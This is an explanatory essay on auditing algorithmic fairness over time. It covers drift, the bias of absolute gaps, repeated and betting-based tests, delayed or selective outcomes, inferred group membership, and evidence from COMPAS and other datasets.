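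Their remedy is to split the stream wherever a detector finds a change, so that each segment is as long as possible without containing drift. On census data with artificial drift, the gap in selection rates was 3.1 points over the whole stream but averaged 28.4 points over the detected segments, almost exactly the same as when the stream was split at the true dates of change. On the stream with the weakest drift, the detector found no change, so the method gave the pooled figure of 1.0 points instead of 2.1. The detector also used only group membership and the correct answers, so it would miss the October drift, in which the tool's errors change but the number of qualified people in each group does not.

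### Why absolute gaps come out too large

Measured gaps with a sign are right on average, but absolute gaps are not, because chance differences in opposite directions no longer cancel out. With no true gap and roughly normal errors, the expected absolute gap is

s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 s,

which for one month of the employer's data is 4.8 points. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, and it almost disappears once chance can no longer reverse the sign of the estimate.

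This makes the mean absolute gap a poor summary of short windows. For the October drift, its true value over twelve months is 3.75 points, but the employer would expect to measure 7.3. For a tool with no gap, the employer would expect to measure 4.8, which is more than the drifting tool's true value. The largest monthly gap is even less reliable. In half of all years with no true gap, the largest measured gap would be above 11 points.

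In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove the general result using Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function, such as the absolute value, is at least the function of the average. They find the same upward bias in other common summaries of many groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates. The bias is worst where some groups are small. In the Adult census data, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people. Leaving out such groups, as New York's hiring rule permits for categories under 2% of the data, reduces the bias but also removes those people from the audit.

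Squared gaps are easier to correct. The expected square of a measured gap is g² + s², so an auditor can subtract an estimate of s². For the October drift, the measured squared monthly gaps would average 95 in expectation, compared with a true average of 56. The subtraction removes this difference on average, but a single year's corrected figure can still be far off or negative. Lum and colleagues apply this correction to the variance of error rates across groups. They also found that the bootstrap, a standard way to attach an interval, brings the bias back because resampling the observed data adds a second layer of sampling noise. Their estimator therefore subtracts both layers. On the Adult data, the usual methods indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected method did not.

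Averaging over more windows does not remove the bias. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period. If the true error rate is 50% in both groups, the expected absolute gap between the measured rates is 1.99 points. Over ten such periods, the expected average gap is still 1.99 points, but its spread is only 32% of the spread for one period, so the extra data make an auditor more confident in the wrong number.

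Sampling noise can make an increase in the gap look smaller when an auditor compares two models. Suppose the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With the same sample sizes, chance inflates the first measured gap by 1.99 points on average but the second by only 0.04, so the expected measured increase is 3.05 points instead of 5. In simulations of this case over ten periods, a common type of 95% interval contained the true increase in only 12% of audits.

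A different interval may fit better but lead to more mistakes. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether updates had changed the absolute gap in true-positive rates. Every audit covered ten periods of 1,250 people each, and a change counted as detected only if the interval lay entirely beyond half a point. They compared two bootstrap intervals of equal width from the same data. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the bootstrap results, and the basic interval flips that range around the original estimate.

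| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Incorrect conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |

With the basic interval, about one conclusion in ten was wrong, and 13 of the 43 errors were claims that updates had reduced a gap when they had not reduced it by the required margin. An organisation that preferred the basic interval for its more definite answers would also get more unjustified reassurance. The percentile interval was safer here, but it reached a correct conclusion in only 4% of audits. In other settings that Ceross and Zhu tried, the basic interval had better coverage, so neither is a safe default.

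### Repeated checks

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if there is no gap. Twelve independent monthly tests then have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of giving at least one false alarm in the year. With 14 groups and two types of error, a monthly monitor runs 336 tests a year and would give about 17 false alarms if no group had a gap.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With twelve tests, an estimate has to be 2.87 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. The chance of detecting the October gap in a given month falls from 57% to 23%, and the chance of detecting it in at least one of the three months is 55%. Four quarterly tests, also Bonferroni-corrected, would detect it 89% of the time. Fewer, larger tests are better here, but partly because the drift began on the first day of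 a quarter.

Overlapping windows make the calculation harder, because neighbouring tests share most of their data. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined a common way to monitor a language model that grades other models' output. An engineer compares the model's grades with human ones over a rolling window and repeats a 5% test after every new observation. On streams where nothing changed, this procedure raised a false alarm 75% of the time. In 60 runs with a real change, 16 of its alarms came before the change.

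Bonferroni's correction also requires the auditor to fix the number of tests in advance, but a monitor may run for as long as the tool is in use. The auditor can instead halve the permitted error at each test, starting at 2.5%. By the tenth test the permitted error is about 0.005%, so the monitor becomes less sensitive the longer it runs.

### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test needs no correction for the number of checks. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) constructs one for gaps between groups. An imagined sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that the tool treats the groups differently.

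In each round, the sceptic takes one new qualified applicant from each group. Let D be +1 if the tool rejects only the applicant from group B, −1 if it rejects only the one from group A, and 0 if it treats both alike. Before seeing the result, the sceptic chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½, using only earlier rounds. A positive stake is a bet that the tool rejects group B more often. The sceptic's wealth K then changes by the rule

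new K = old K × (1 + λD).

If both groups have the same rejection rate, D is zero on average and no stake is profitable on average. If the rates differ, a sceptic who bets in the right direction increases their wealth. Wealth therefore measures the evidence against equal treatment, and the test raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

To see why this threshold works, suppose the rates are equal and the sceptic stops playing on reaching 20. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth at any later date is still 1. Wealth is never negative, so if the sceptic has reached 20 by that date with probability P, the expected wealth is at least 20 × P. Hence P is at most 1/20. This holds for every date, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). An auditor can therefore check the wealth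 after every applicant, stop early or continue past the planned end without raising that chance above 5%.

After the October change, the tool rejects only the group B applicant in 28% of pairs (0.35 × 0.80) and only the group A applicant in 13% (0.20 × 0.65). The best constant stake is 0.37, at which typical wealth grows by 2.8% per pair and reaches 20 after about 107 pairs, or a little over two months. Pairing leaves most of group A's data unused. Chugg and colleagues let the sceptic bet against the average result of all group A applicants since the last bet, which would reduce the delay to about 64 group B applicants. These figures assume that the sceptic knows the best stake. In practice, the method estimates it from earlier results, so the delay is longer.

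With enough data, this test would raise an alarm for a gap of half a point. An auditor with a tolerance of 5 points can subtract 0.05 from D before multiplying by a stake that is never negative, so the game is profitable only if the gap exceeds the tolerance. A second game with the groups reversed covers harm to group A, and each game must reach 40 to keep their combined false alarm rate within 5%. Detecting the October drift would then take about 165 applicants from group B, again with the best stake and the averages for group A. That is more than three months, compared with about five weeks for the test against zero.

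Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with an ordinary test on credit, census and insurance data. When they repeated the ordinary test on each new batch without correction, its false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded 50%. When they corrected it by halving the permitted error each time, it was usually slower than betting at the same false-alarm rate. Betting also detected the gap sooner than the corrected test when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps on the census data. In Li's experiments, a betting test detected a real change in the grading model in all 60 runs, while a Page-Hinkley detector tuned to the same false-alarm limit detected a real change in the same kind of data only 8% of the time.

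### Restarting a test that began at launch

A test that started in January may be slow to detect a gap that opens in October, because the sceptic can lose money while there is no gap. At a constant stake of 0.37, one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.37 × 0.63, or 0.86. After 450 pairs without a gap, typical wealth would be about 0.00003. From October, wealth would take about 370 pairs to get back to 1 and another 107 to reach 20, so the alarm would come more than nine months after the change instead of two.

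The method of Chugg and colleagues avoids most of this loss by keeping the stake close to zero until the results favour one side. But its adjustments to the stake shrink as data accumulate. After 450 pairs, each pair with unequal results moves the stake by only about 0.015. A rough calculation puts the delay for the October drift at about four months. Chugg and colleagues state that drift slows their test by no more than a constant factor, but this factor also applies to the time before the change, and their proof allows a delay as long as that whole period. If a gap opened after five years, the alarm could take another five years and still meet the guarantee.

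Restarting solves this problem. Shin and colleagues begin a new game at every step and keep all the old ones running. The games that began just before the change have lost little and soon grow. Their detector adds up the wealth from all the games, which takes only one line of computation if every game uses the same stake in a given round:

new total = (old total + 1) × (1 + λD).

The alarm goes off when the total reaches 1/α. The guarantee is weaker than before because it limits only how often false alarms occur, and the detector will eventually give one, as CUSUM does. If there is no gap, each game has an expected wealth of at most 1. There are n games after n steps, so the expected total is at most n. Since the total is at least 1/α when the alarm goes off, the average number of steps to a false alarm is at least 1/α.

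The guaranteed average time before a false alarm depends on the length of a step. With a threshold of 20, it is 20 months if each step is a month, but only 20 pairs if each step is a pair of applicants, and this employer receives that many in less than two weeks. With one step per pair, guaranteeing an average of ten years would require a threshold of 6,000. Even then, the October drift would take only two to three months to detect with the best stake.

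An auditor can keep the 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm by dividing the initial unit of money among all the games, but Shin and colleagues warn that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Suppose the game that starts in month k gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of a unit, so that the shares never add up to more than 1. The game that starts in the tenth month has 1/110 of a unit and must multiply it by 2,200 to reach 20 units, which would take about 270 pairs, or more than five months. For a change ten years after launch, detection would take about nine months.

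Xu's study includes both kinds of test. One, begun in January 2016, checked whether the relation between score and early repayment had weakened beyond a fixed limit. By August 2025 it had given no alarm for either the retrained model or a model frozen in 2015. The other started a new interval estimate every month and raised an alarm when the intervals no longer shared any value. Its alarms indicated a weaker relation for the frozen model in April 2018 and a stronger one for the retrained model in August 2019. The first test was not necessarily slow, because a relation can change without crossing the limit. The second test guarantees only an average of 20 months between false alarms, which allows for several in nearly ten years. But when Xu simulated the same loans with a constant relation, the second test gave false alarms in at most about 4% of runs.

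All these guarantees require the bets to be fair when there is no gap. Clusters of similar applicants can make them unfair. After the tool has rejected several similar applicants from group B, a sceptic could profit by betting that it will reject the next one, even if both groups had the same rejection rate over the year. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports an extreme failure on real forecasting data, where restarted detectors raised alarms in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold. It recommends that users report how often the monitor, exactly as deployed, raises alarms on data without drift. This requires good evidence that the data contain no drift.

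### Many groups at once

Betting tests can be checked often without penalty, but testing more groups still reduces power. A single test on everyone avoids that loss but dilutes a change in one group. In Li's experiments with graded text, one betting test per quality measure, pooled over all topics, never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did.

*E-FairDrift* (2026), a method presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, combines separate tests with a search for subgroups. It first looks for groups of similar cases in a model's internal representations, confidence or errors, so it doesn't need a list of groups. It then tracks each subgroup with an e-process. The sceptic's wealth is one example of an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops, provided nothing has changed. The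 program has to choose the subgroups before it receives the results it bets on. Otherwise, it could pick a subgroup because of a chance run of errors and then count those errors as evidence.

E-FairDrift uses a procedure called e-BH to decide which subgroups to report. It ranks the e-values (current amounts of evidence) of all m subgroups from highest to lowest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least m/(kα), and reports the top k subgroups. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported subgroups to α, even when the subgroups overlap. With 100 subgroups and a limit of 5%, a subgroup reported alone needs an e-value of at least 2,000, but ten can be reported together if each has at least 200. Bonferroni's correction would require 2,000 for each. The limit on false alarms applies to any one reporting date, not to all the alarms the monitor ever gives.

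In tests with artificial drift, E-FairDrift detected harmful changes in hidden subgroups in 53% of streams with medium-severity drift and 77% of those with high-severity drift. It did much better than a monitor of the overall results and nearly as well as one that knew the true groups. It gave no false alarms in 30 runs without drift, a result presented only as a basic check. Even if 5% of such runs gave a false alarm, a set of 30 would have none about one time in five.

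### Estimating the gap at every moment

Some auditors want a current estimate of the gap with an error margin, not just an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides one for systems that don't change. It models the stream of applicants and decisions as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. These probabilities can be unknown, but they must be constant. After each observation, the monitor computes an interval for the gap, and the interval narrows as the history grows.

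The monitor comes in two versions. The pointwise version guarantees that the interval is correct with, say, 95% probability at any one moment, so an auditor who checks it repeatedly has the same problem as with monthly tests. The uniform version guarantees with 95% probability that every interval is correct, at all times. Its intervals are wider, but the auditor can check them as often as necessary.

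Neither guarantee applies after the October change, because the probabilities are no longer constant. An estimate that weights all past cases equally would move slowly from zero towards 3.75 points in December, and its narrow interval would make it look more precise than it is.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier monitor that follows a changing system without discarding old data. It requires a rule for how each event changes a group's average. In the paper's example, a bank lends to two groups, and when a borrower in a group of N people repays, that person's credit score rises by one point and the group's average by 1/N. The monitor uses this rule to adjust all its earlier observations to the present, so the error margin can stay small even as the system changes.

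That solves the problem of window length where such a rule exists, as it might for credit scores. The employer has no such rule for its hiring tool, because nobody can predict how much a new kind of certificate or a factory closure will change the rejection rate of qualified applicants in group B. The employer therefore can't correct September's cases to make them representative of October.

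## When outcomes or group membership are late or missing

The calculations so far assume that the employer soon learns whether each applicant was qualified, including those the tool rejected, and knows each applicant's group. In practice, an outcome may arrive years later or never, and an organisation may have no right to ask about group membership. The tool's decisions may also change the outcomes. Any of these problems can hide a gap or make one appear where there is none.

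### Late outcomes

COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. A false positive is someone who received a high risk score but didn't reoffend in that time, so nobody can confirm one until the two years have passed. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) replayed, in date order, records of COMPAS screenings from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, as if a monitor had been running at the time. The monitor counted each defendant 730 days after the screening and compared error rates between groups, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. It established a gap in false-positive rates between Black and white defendants less than a month after the first outcomes became available, and the gap then stayed well above the tolerance.

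Baumeister and colleagues consider the first two years a minor drawback because courts use such programs for a long time. That is reasonable for a gap that exists from the start, but if a gap opens in the tenth year of use, the first false positives it causes still take two years to confirm. In the replay, the alarm would have come in early 2015, when every defendant in the data already had a score.

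The replay also doesn't test how well the monitor detects drift. The monitor's counts cover the whole history, so they would dilute a gap that opened later, as a pooled audit does. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the software that can also calculate the rates over a recent window.

To avoid false alarms from the first few cases, the monitor adds imaginary cases to each group:

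estimated rate = (observed errors + γκ)/(observed cases + κ),

where κ is the number of imaginary cases and γ is the error rate among them. The COMPAS replay used 100 imaginary cases and a rate of 50%. These settings can mislead if one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose the hiring employer applied them to monthly windows with 450 qualified applicants from group A and 50 from group B. A true false-negative rate of 20% in both groups would appear as about 25% for group A and 40% for group B, because the imaginary cases outnumber group B's real ones. With γ set to 20%, this false gap would disappear.

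### Which date a window should use

A monitor can group late outcomes by decision date or by arrival date. If every outcome takes equally long to arrive, the choice only shifts the results in time. But suppose half of the employer's outcomes arrive after three months and half after nine. Outcomes arriving in January then belong to applicants from October and the previous April. The 15-point gap that opened in October would appear as 7.5 points from January to June and reach its full size only in July. If the monitor grouped outcomes by decision date, October's applicants would show the full gap in January, provided the outcomes that arrived early were typical of that month.

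Early outcomes are often unrepresentative. Reoffending can become known within days, while its absence takes two years to establish. Suppose a program screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 people in group A and 500 in group B eventually reoffend. In both groups, the program gives a high score to 60% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else, so the true false-positive rate is 20% in each. After six months, 40% of the eventual reoffenders have reoffended, regardless of score. An auditor who counted everyone else as a non-reoffender would find false-positive rates of 28% for group A and 35% for group B. This 7-point gap exists only because more of the people counted as non-reoffenders in group B will reoffend later.

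The COMPAS monitor avoids this error by waiting 730 days before it counts anyone, including people who reoffend sooner. An auditor who can't wait that long could compare decisions of the same age, such as July's and October's decisions, each three months after they were made. If early outcomes are biased in the same way each time, the bias largely cancels out. But a change in how quickly outcomes arrive could still look like drift.

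The monitor also has to keep the original decision for each case. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes a queue of pending cases in which the program scores the prediction the model made when each case arrived, even if the model has since learned from other cases. If an employer updated its tool in November and then ran October's applicants through the new version, it would measure the new version's errors instead of the errors that affected those applicants.

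Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, propose a provisional estimate for pending cases. An applicant to whom the model gives a 30% probability of being qualified counts as 0.3 of a qualified applicant and 0.7 of an unqualified one until the true outcome is known. The estimate is only as good as the model's calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of applicants with a 30% score are in fact qualified. In tests on real data, the method recovered the true-positive rate in some settings but only partly corrected the true-negative rate. If a window contains no confirmed cases of a class, the method reports no rate for that class, because a default of 0% or 100% would create an artificial jump.

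The provisional estimate is poor at detecting concept drift because it relies on probabilities that the drift makes wrong. After October, the scores of group B's applicants would still reflect the old relation between résumés and qualifications. The provisional false-negative rate would therefore stay near 20% until real outcomes replaced the estimates.

### Outcomes that never arrive

An employer rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which named this problem, uses the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to studies where only selected patients receive the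 definitive test.

If the tool's decision is final, the employer can't measure a false-negative rate. It can confirm that someone is qualified only if the tool passed them, so the observed rates for both groups, and the gap between them, are zero in every window.

The records of accepted applicants also do little to narrow the possible values of the true false-negative rate. In the first screening example, the tool passed 720 qualified applicants from group A and rejected 3,120 applicants from that group. If none of the rejected applicants were qualified, the false-negative rate would be zero, and if all of them were, it would be 81%. Assuming that between 1% and 5% were qualified narrows the range to 4–18%. This range is still wider than the 8-point gap the auditor was trying to measure.

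Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate such ranges for 372,346 personal loan applications to an Australian bank, which funded about a third of them. They assume that unfunded applicants are at least as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded characteristics, but at most Γ times as likely. Among funded loans, a credit score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it. Across all applicants, the score was still less accurate for the lower-income group if Γ was below 1.69. Above that value, the ranges for the two income groups overlap, so the data can't show which group has the larger error. More data on funded loans would not reveal the true value of Γ, so an auditor has to justify it on other grounds.

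In many organisations, people can overrule the tool, so the organisation learns the outcomes of some applicants the tool rejected. The measured error rate then depends on whom they choose to reconsider. Suppose managers interview some rejected applicants and learn from the interviews who is qualified. In group A, the tool rejects 20 of every 100 qualified applicants, and managers interview ten of those 20. The employer therefore knows of 90 qualified applicants, ten of whom the tool rejected, and measures a false-negative rate of 11.1%. The table gives four possibilities for group B, also per 100 qualified applicants.

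| Group B | Tool rejects | Managers interview | Measured false-negative rate | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment as group A | 20 | 10 | 11.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer interviews | 20 | 2 | 2.4% | −8.7 | 0 |
| More interviews | 20 | 20 | 20.0% | +8.9 | 0 |
| Tool drifts, fewer interviews | 35 | 8 | 11.0% | −0.2 | +15 |

If managers interview more of group B's rejected applicants, the tool appears to get worse for that group because the employer discovers more of the tool's mistakes. If they interview fewer just as the tool gets worse, a 15-point gap almost disappears. A monitor should therefore also record the share of each group's rejected applicants that managers interview, so that an auditor can see whether this share changed when the gap did.

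*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows how large such a distortion may be. Kallus and Zhou used the New York police's records of street stops, in which officers found out whether people had a weapon only if they stopped them. They trained a model to predict who was innocent and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct, the estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but it was 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

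These estimates depend on the weights being right. Reweighting works only if, among people in the same group with the same recorded characteristics, an officer's decision to stop someone was unrelated to whether that person had a weapon. If officers reacted to something the records omit, the weights don't remove the bias. Kallus and Zhou give a similar warning about loans, since applicants with better credit may borrow elsewhere and be missing from the outcome data.

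### Missing group data

US lenders must show that they don't discriminate by race, but credit card and car loan companies generally can't ask applicants their race unless answering is voluntary. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines how regulators have estimated race from other information instead. The standard method uses census data on surnames and places of residence to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each group. It assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race. A US regulator used the method to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. This was controversial, partly because other studies had found that the method overestimated disparities.

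An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. A threshold rule assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cutoff, such as 50%. A weighted estimate splits each person between the groups, so someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the errors with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the rest are in group B. In their first example, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, it approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of group A and 30% of group B in the poor one. The table adds a third case, in which the same 200 people are qualified job applicants after the October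 drift and the hiring tool rejects 20% of group A and 35% of group B in both neighbourhoods. Gaps in approval are group A's rate minus group B's.

| | True gap | Threshold rule | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approval favours group B within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| False-negative rates after October | 15 | 6 | 2.4 |

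The threshold rule overestimates the gap in both loan examples because it counts every approved applicant from the rich neighbourhood as a member of group A. The weighted estimate is exact if the groups have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood. When the tool approves neighbours from different groups at different rates, as it does after October, the weighted estimate misses most of the gap, and an audit using it with a 5-point tolerance would pass the tool. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on real mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy for race. The threshold rule generally overestimated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the cutoff, while the weighted estimate tended to be too low.

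The estimated gap may also change while the tool's error rates stay the same, for example if many members of group B move to the rich neighbourhood but the monitor keeps using old census data. Monitoring false-negative rates also requires accurate probabilities of group membership for qualified applicants, but census data describe everyone who lives in an area.

### Decisions that change outcomes

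Complete and timely records can still mislead if people act on the predictions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will get worse. In each of two groups, 100 patients would get worse without extra treatment, and the model flags 80 of them. The treatment works for 40 of the flagged patients in group A but for none in group B. The hospital's records then show that 60 patients in group A got worse. The model missed 20 of them, so its false-negative rate is 33%, compared with 20% for group B. The model seems to perform worse for group A because the treatment worked better there.

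Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, analyse this effect in general. Let D be 1 if a person receives a treatment or a loan and 0 otherwise. Let Y⁰ be the outcome that the person would have without it, and Y¹ the outcome with it. The outcome that occurs is

Y = (1 − D) × Y⁰ + D × Y¹.

Mishler and Dalmasso hold the population fixed, including people's hidden characteristics and both possible outcomes for each person. If doctors or lenders change their decisions once they have the model, the decision D changes, so the outcome Y can change for people with the same inputs. This is concept drift, even though the people are the same. False-negative and false-positive rates depend on Y, so they can change too, possibly more in one group than in the other.

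In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome is whether a loan applicant becomes a homeowner, and getting a loan multiplies the odds of this by ten. The model's predictions are deliberately unrelated to anything else about the applicant, so its error rates are the same in both groups at first. Loan officers then approve more applicants from the poorer group who have a positive prediction. More of these applicants become homeowners, which makes their positive predictions correct, and both of the group's error rates fall. With the paper's figures, approving all such applicants would lower the group's false-positive rate from 31% to 14% and its false-negative rate from 69% to 65%, while the other group's rates would not change. This opens a gap between the groups even though the policy only helped the poorer one, so an alarm would not be evidence of harm.

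Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) holds throughout this simulation because the model gives positive predictions to 31% of each group before and after the change. Mishler and Dalmasso prove that these shares don't change unless the model or the population changes, because the shares don't depend on outcomes. An audit of selection rates, such as New York's audit of hiring tools, therefore can't detect a gap in error rates that arises this way.

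Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining errors by Y⁰, the outcome without the intervention. In the hospital example, the model's false-negative rate would then be 20% for both groups, however well the treatment worked. But the hospital can't observe Y⁰ for treated patients. It would have to estimate it from similar untreated patients, which is reliable only if its records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Monitors of programs like COMPAS face the same problem. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, the defendant cannot reoffend outside and may be counted as a false positive.

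### Monitoring scores instead of errors

A monitor that compares the model's scores between groups needs no outcomes. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) propose one such measure, quantile demographic disparity, in *FairCanary*. The monitor ranks each group's members by score, divides each group into the same number of equal bins, such as tenths, and subtracts one group's average score from the other's in each bin. For example, it compares the lowest-scoring tenth of women with the lowest-scoring tenth of men. It can therefore detect a difference among people with low scores even if the groups' selection rates are equal.

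Ghosh and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second of three days, they introduced a data error that removed postgraduate degrees from women's records. With everyone in a single bin, the average difference between women's and men's predicted salaries fell from $156 to −$8,677, and it returned to its usual range when the error stopped. The program also identified education as the main cause. They then tried two ordinary measures, the difference and the ratio of selection rates, counting a predicted salary above $50,000, $100,000 or $200,000 as selection. The difference never reached its alarm level, and the ratio did so only at $200,000.

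FairCanary is therefore useful for finding faults in the data or the model within a day. It can't establish that the scores are right for both groups, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend using it alongside measures that require outcomes. The next table shows an example where the scores don't change but the false-negative gap grows. The tool in the example gives every applicant one of two scores and passes those with the high score.

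| | Group A, all year | Group B to September | Group B from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a high score, whom the tool passes | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| of whom qualified | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Applicants with a low score, whom the tool rejects | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| of whom qualified | 40 | 40 | 86 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 35% |

From October, more people in group B have learned the trade without a degree, and the tool gives them the same low score as before. FairCanary would report no difference between the groups in any bin, and an audit of selection rates would report an impact ratio of exactly 1. The outcomes of the people the tool passed would not reveal the change either, because 80% of those people are qualified in every column, and the only evidence of the change is among the rejected applicants.

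The two groups' scores can also diverge without any change in error rates, as selection rates did in the earlier example where group A's qualified share doubled. An alarm from a score monitor is a reason to investigate, but the investigator needs outcomes to decide whether the tool fails the audit.

The same limit applies to measures of how an organisation makes its decisions. Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to track the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025, based on records that EU law requires platforms to submit. The daily share of automated decisions was consistently above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content, it often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. A monthly average would conceal how this difference between the groups changed over the week. The records don't show which decisions were wrong, so they can't establish a gap in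 error rates.

### Checking a random sample

An employer can get the missing outcomes by having a panel assess a random sample of the applicants whom the tool rejected. Some applicants can have a higher chance of selection than others. For example, the panel might assess one in five applicants who narrowly missed the passing score and one in 20 of the rest. Each assessed applicant has a weight of one divided by their chance of selection, so a person with a one-in-20 chance represents 20 people. Kallus and Zhou's reweighting uses the same principle, but they had to estimate the weights from the police's past behaviour. The employer sets the chances itself, so it doesn't need to assume that its records explain who was assessed. However, every rejected applicant must have some chance of selection, and the panel has to assess everyone selected.

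This method can detect the drift in the last table, but it requires many assessments. If the panel assessed 80 of group B's 800 rejected applicants after October, it would find about nine qualified people, each of whom represents ten. The estimated false-negative rate would be about 35%, with a 95% interval from roughly 18% to 46%, which includes the old rate of 20%. The panel would need to assess about 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from a known rate of 20%. It would need about 230 from each group to have the same chance of detecting the gap between the groups, because group A's rate would also come from a sample. The employer could use the weighted results in the betting test and check them as often as it liked, as long as it fixed each person's chance of being selected for assessment before seeing the result.

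An employer has to spend time assessing rejected applicants, but other organisations would have to take greater risks to collect similar evidence. A bank would have to lend to people it expects to default and then wait for the outcome, so sampling would make the evidence more complete but wouldn't provide it any sooner. A court can't release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous. Its auditors have to rely on ranges like those of Rambachan and colleagues, which may be too wide to show whether a gap has changed.

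## What real data show when group gaps are tracked over time

Most of the figures so far describe an invented employer or drift that researchers created. Evidence from real records is scarcer because, as Roy and colleagues point out, most research on audits evaluates a model at one point in time. The ideal study would follow a classifier in use and report both each group's error rates in every window and the gap pooled over the whole period, so that readers could compare the windowed and pooled results. No published study appears to do all of this. The replay of COMPAS records by Baumeister and colleagues comes close, since courts used the program and the monitor measured its errors by group. But the gap was outside the tolerance almost from the start, so the program would have failed a pooled audit too.

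### Passing on average and failing in the worst month

Almuzaini, Pennock and colleagues (2022), in *ABCinML*, come closest to reporting both static audit and windowed monitoring results on the same data. They tested simple classifiers month by month on dated public records. One classifier predicted which of 612,262 classroom funding requests, posted by US teachers between 2005 and 2013, would succeed, and the groups were richer and poorer school districts. Another predicted which of 60,287 online comments were toxic, with comments grouped by the gender they mentioned. Nobody used these classifiers to make real decisions.

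The researchers trained each classifier in four ways. The table gives the average and largest absolute monthly gaps in selection rates between groups, in percentage points. The paper doesn't specify the measure used for the largest gaps, but it is probably selection rates, since they are the paper's main measure and the values fit its charts.

| | Funding, average gap | Funding, largest gap | Toxicity, average gap | Toxicity, largest gap |
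|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 30.9 | 43.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 |
| Trained once, with a fairness correction | 15.3 | 26.1 | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| Corrected and retrained every month | 7.1 | 34.9 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Retrained to fit a forecast of next month's groups | 6.4 | 18.0 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the funding classifier retrained every month would pass on its average gap of 7.1 points but fail badly in its worst month. The toxicity classifier with a one-off correction would also pass on average but fail in its worst month. These averages are means of absolute monthly gaps. Pooling the months would usually give a smaller gap, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a pooled audit would probably have passed both classifiers unless the mix of cases shifted.

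Monthly retraining more than halved the funding classifier's average gap compared with the one-off correction, but its largest monthly gap rose from 26.1 to 34.9 points. In one case the gap changed by 21.8 points from one month to the next. An auditor who saw only the average would miss that retraining had made the classifier less fair to people who applied in the worst month.

Chance inflates the largest of many monthly gaps, but it can't explain all of these. The toxicity data contain about 2,500 comments a month. If they were split evenly between the groups, the standard error of a monthly gap would be at most 2 points, and the largest of 24 random gaps would typically be 4 to 5 points. So chance could explain much of the 7.2-point gap in the last row, but not the 17.9-point gap in the first. The funding data average roughly 6,000 requests a month, so a gap of 35 points is far too large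 to be noise, unless it comes from a month with very few requests.

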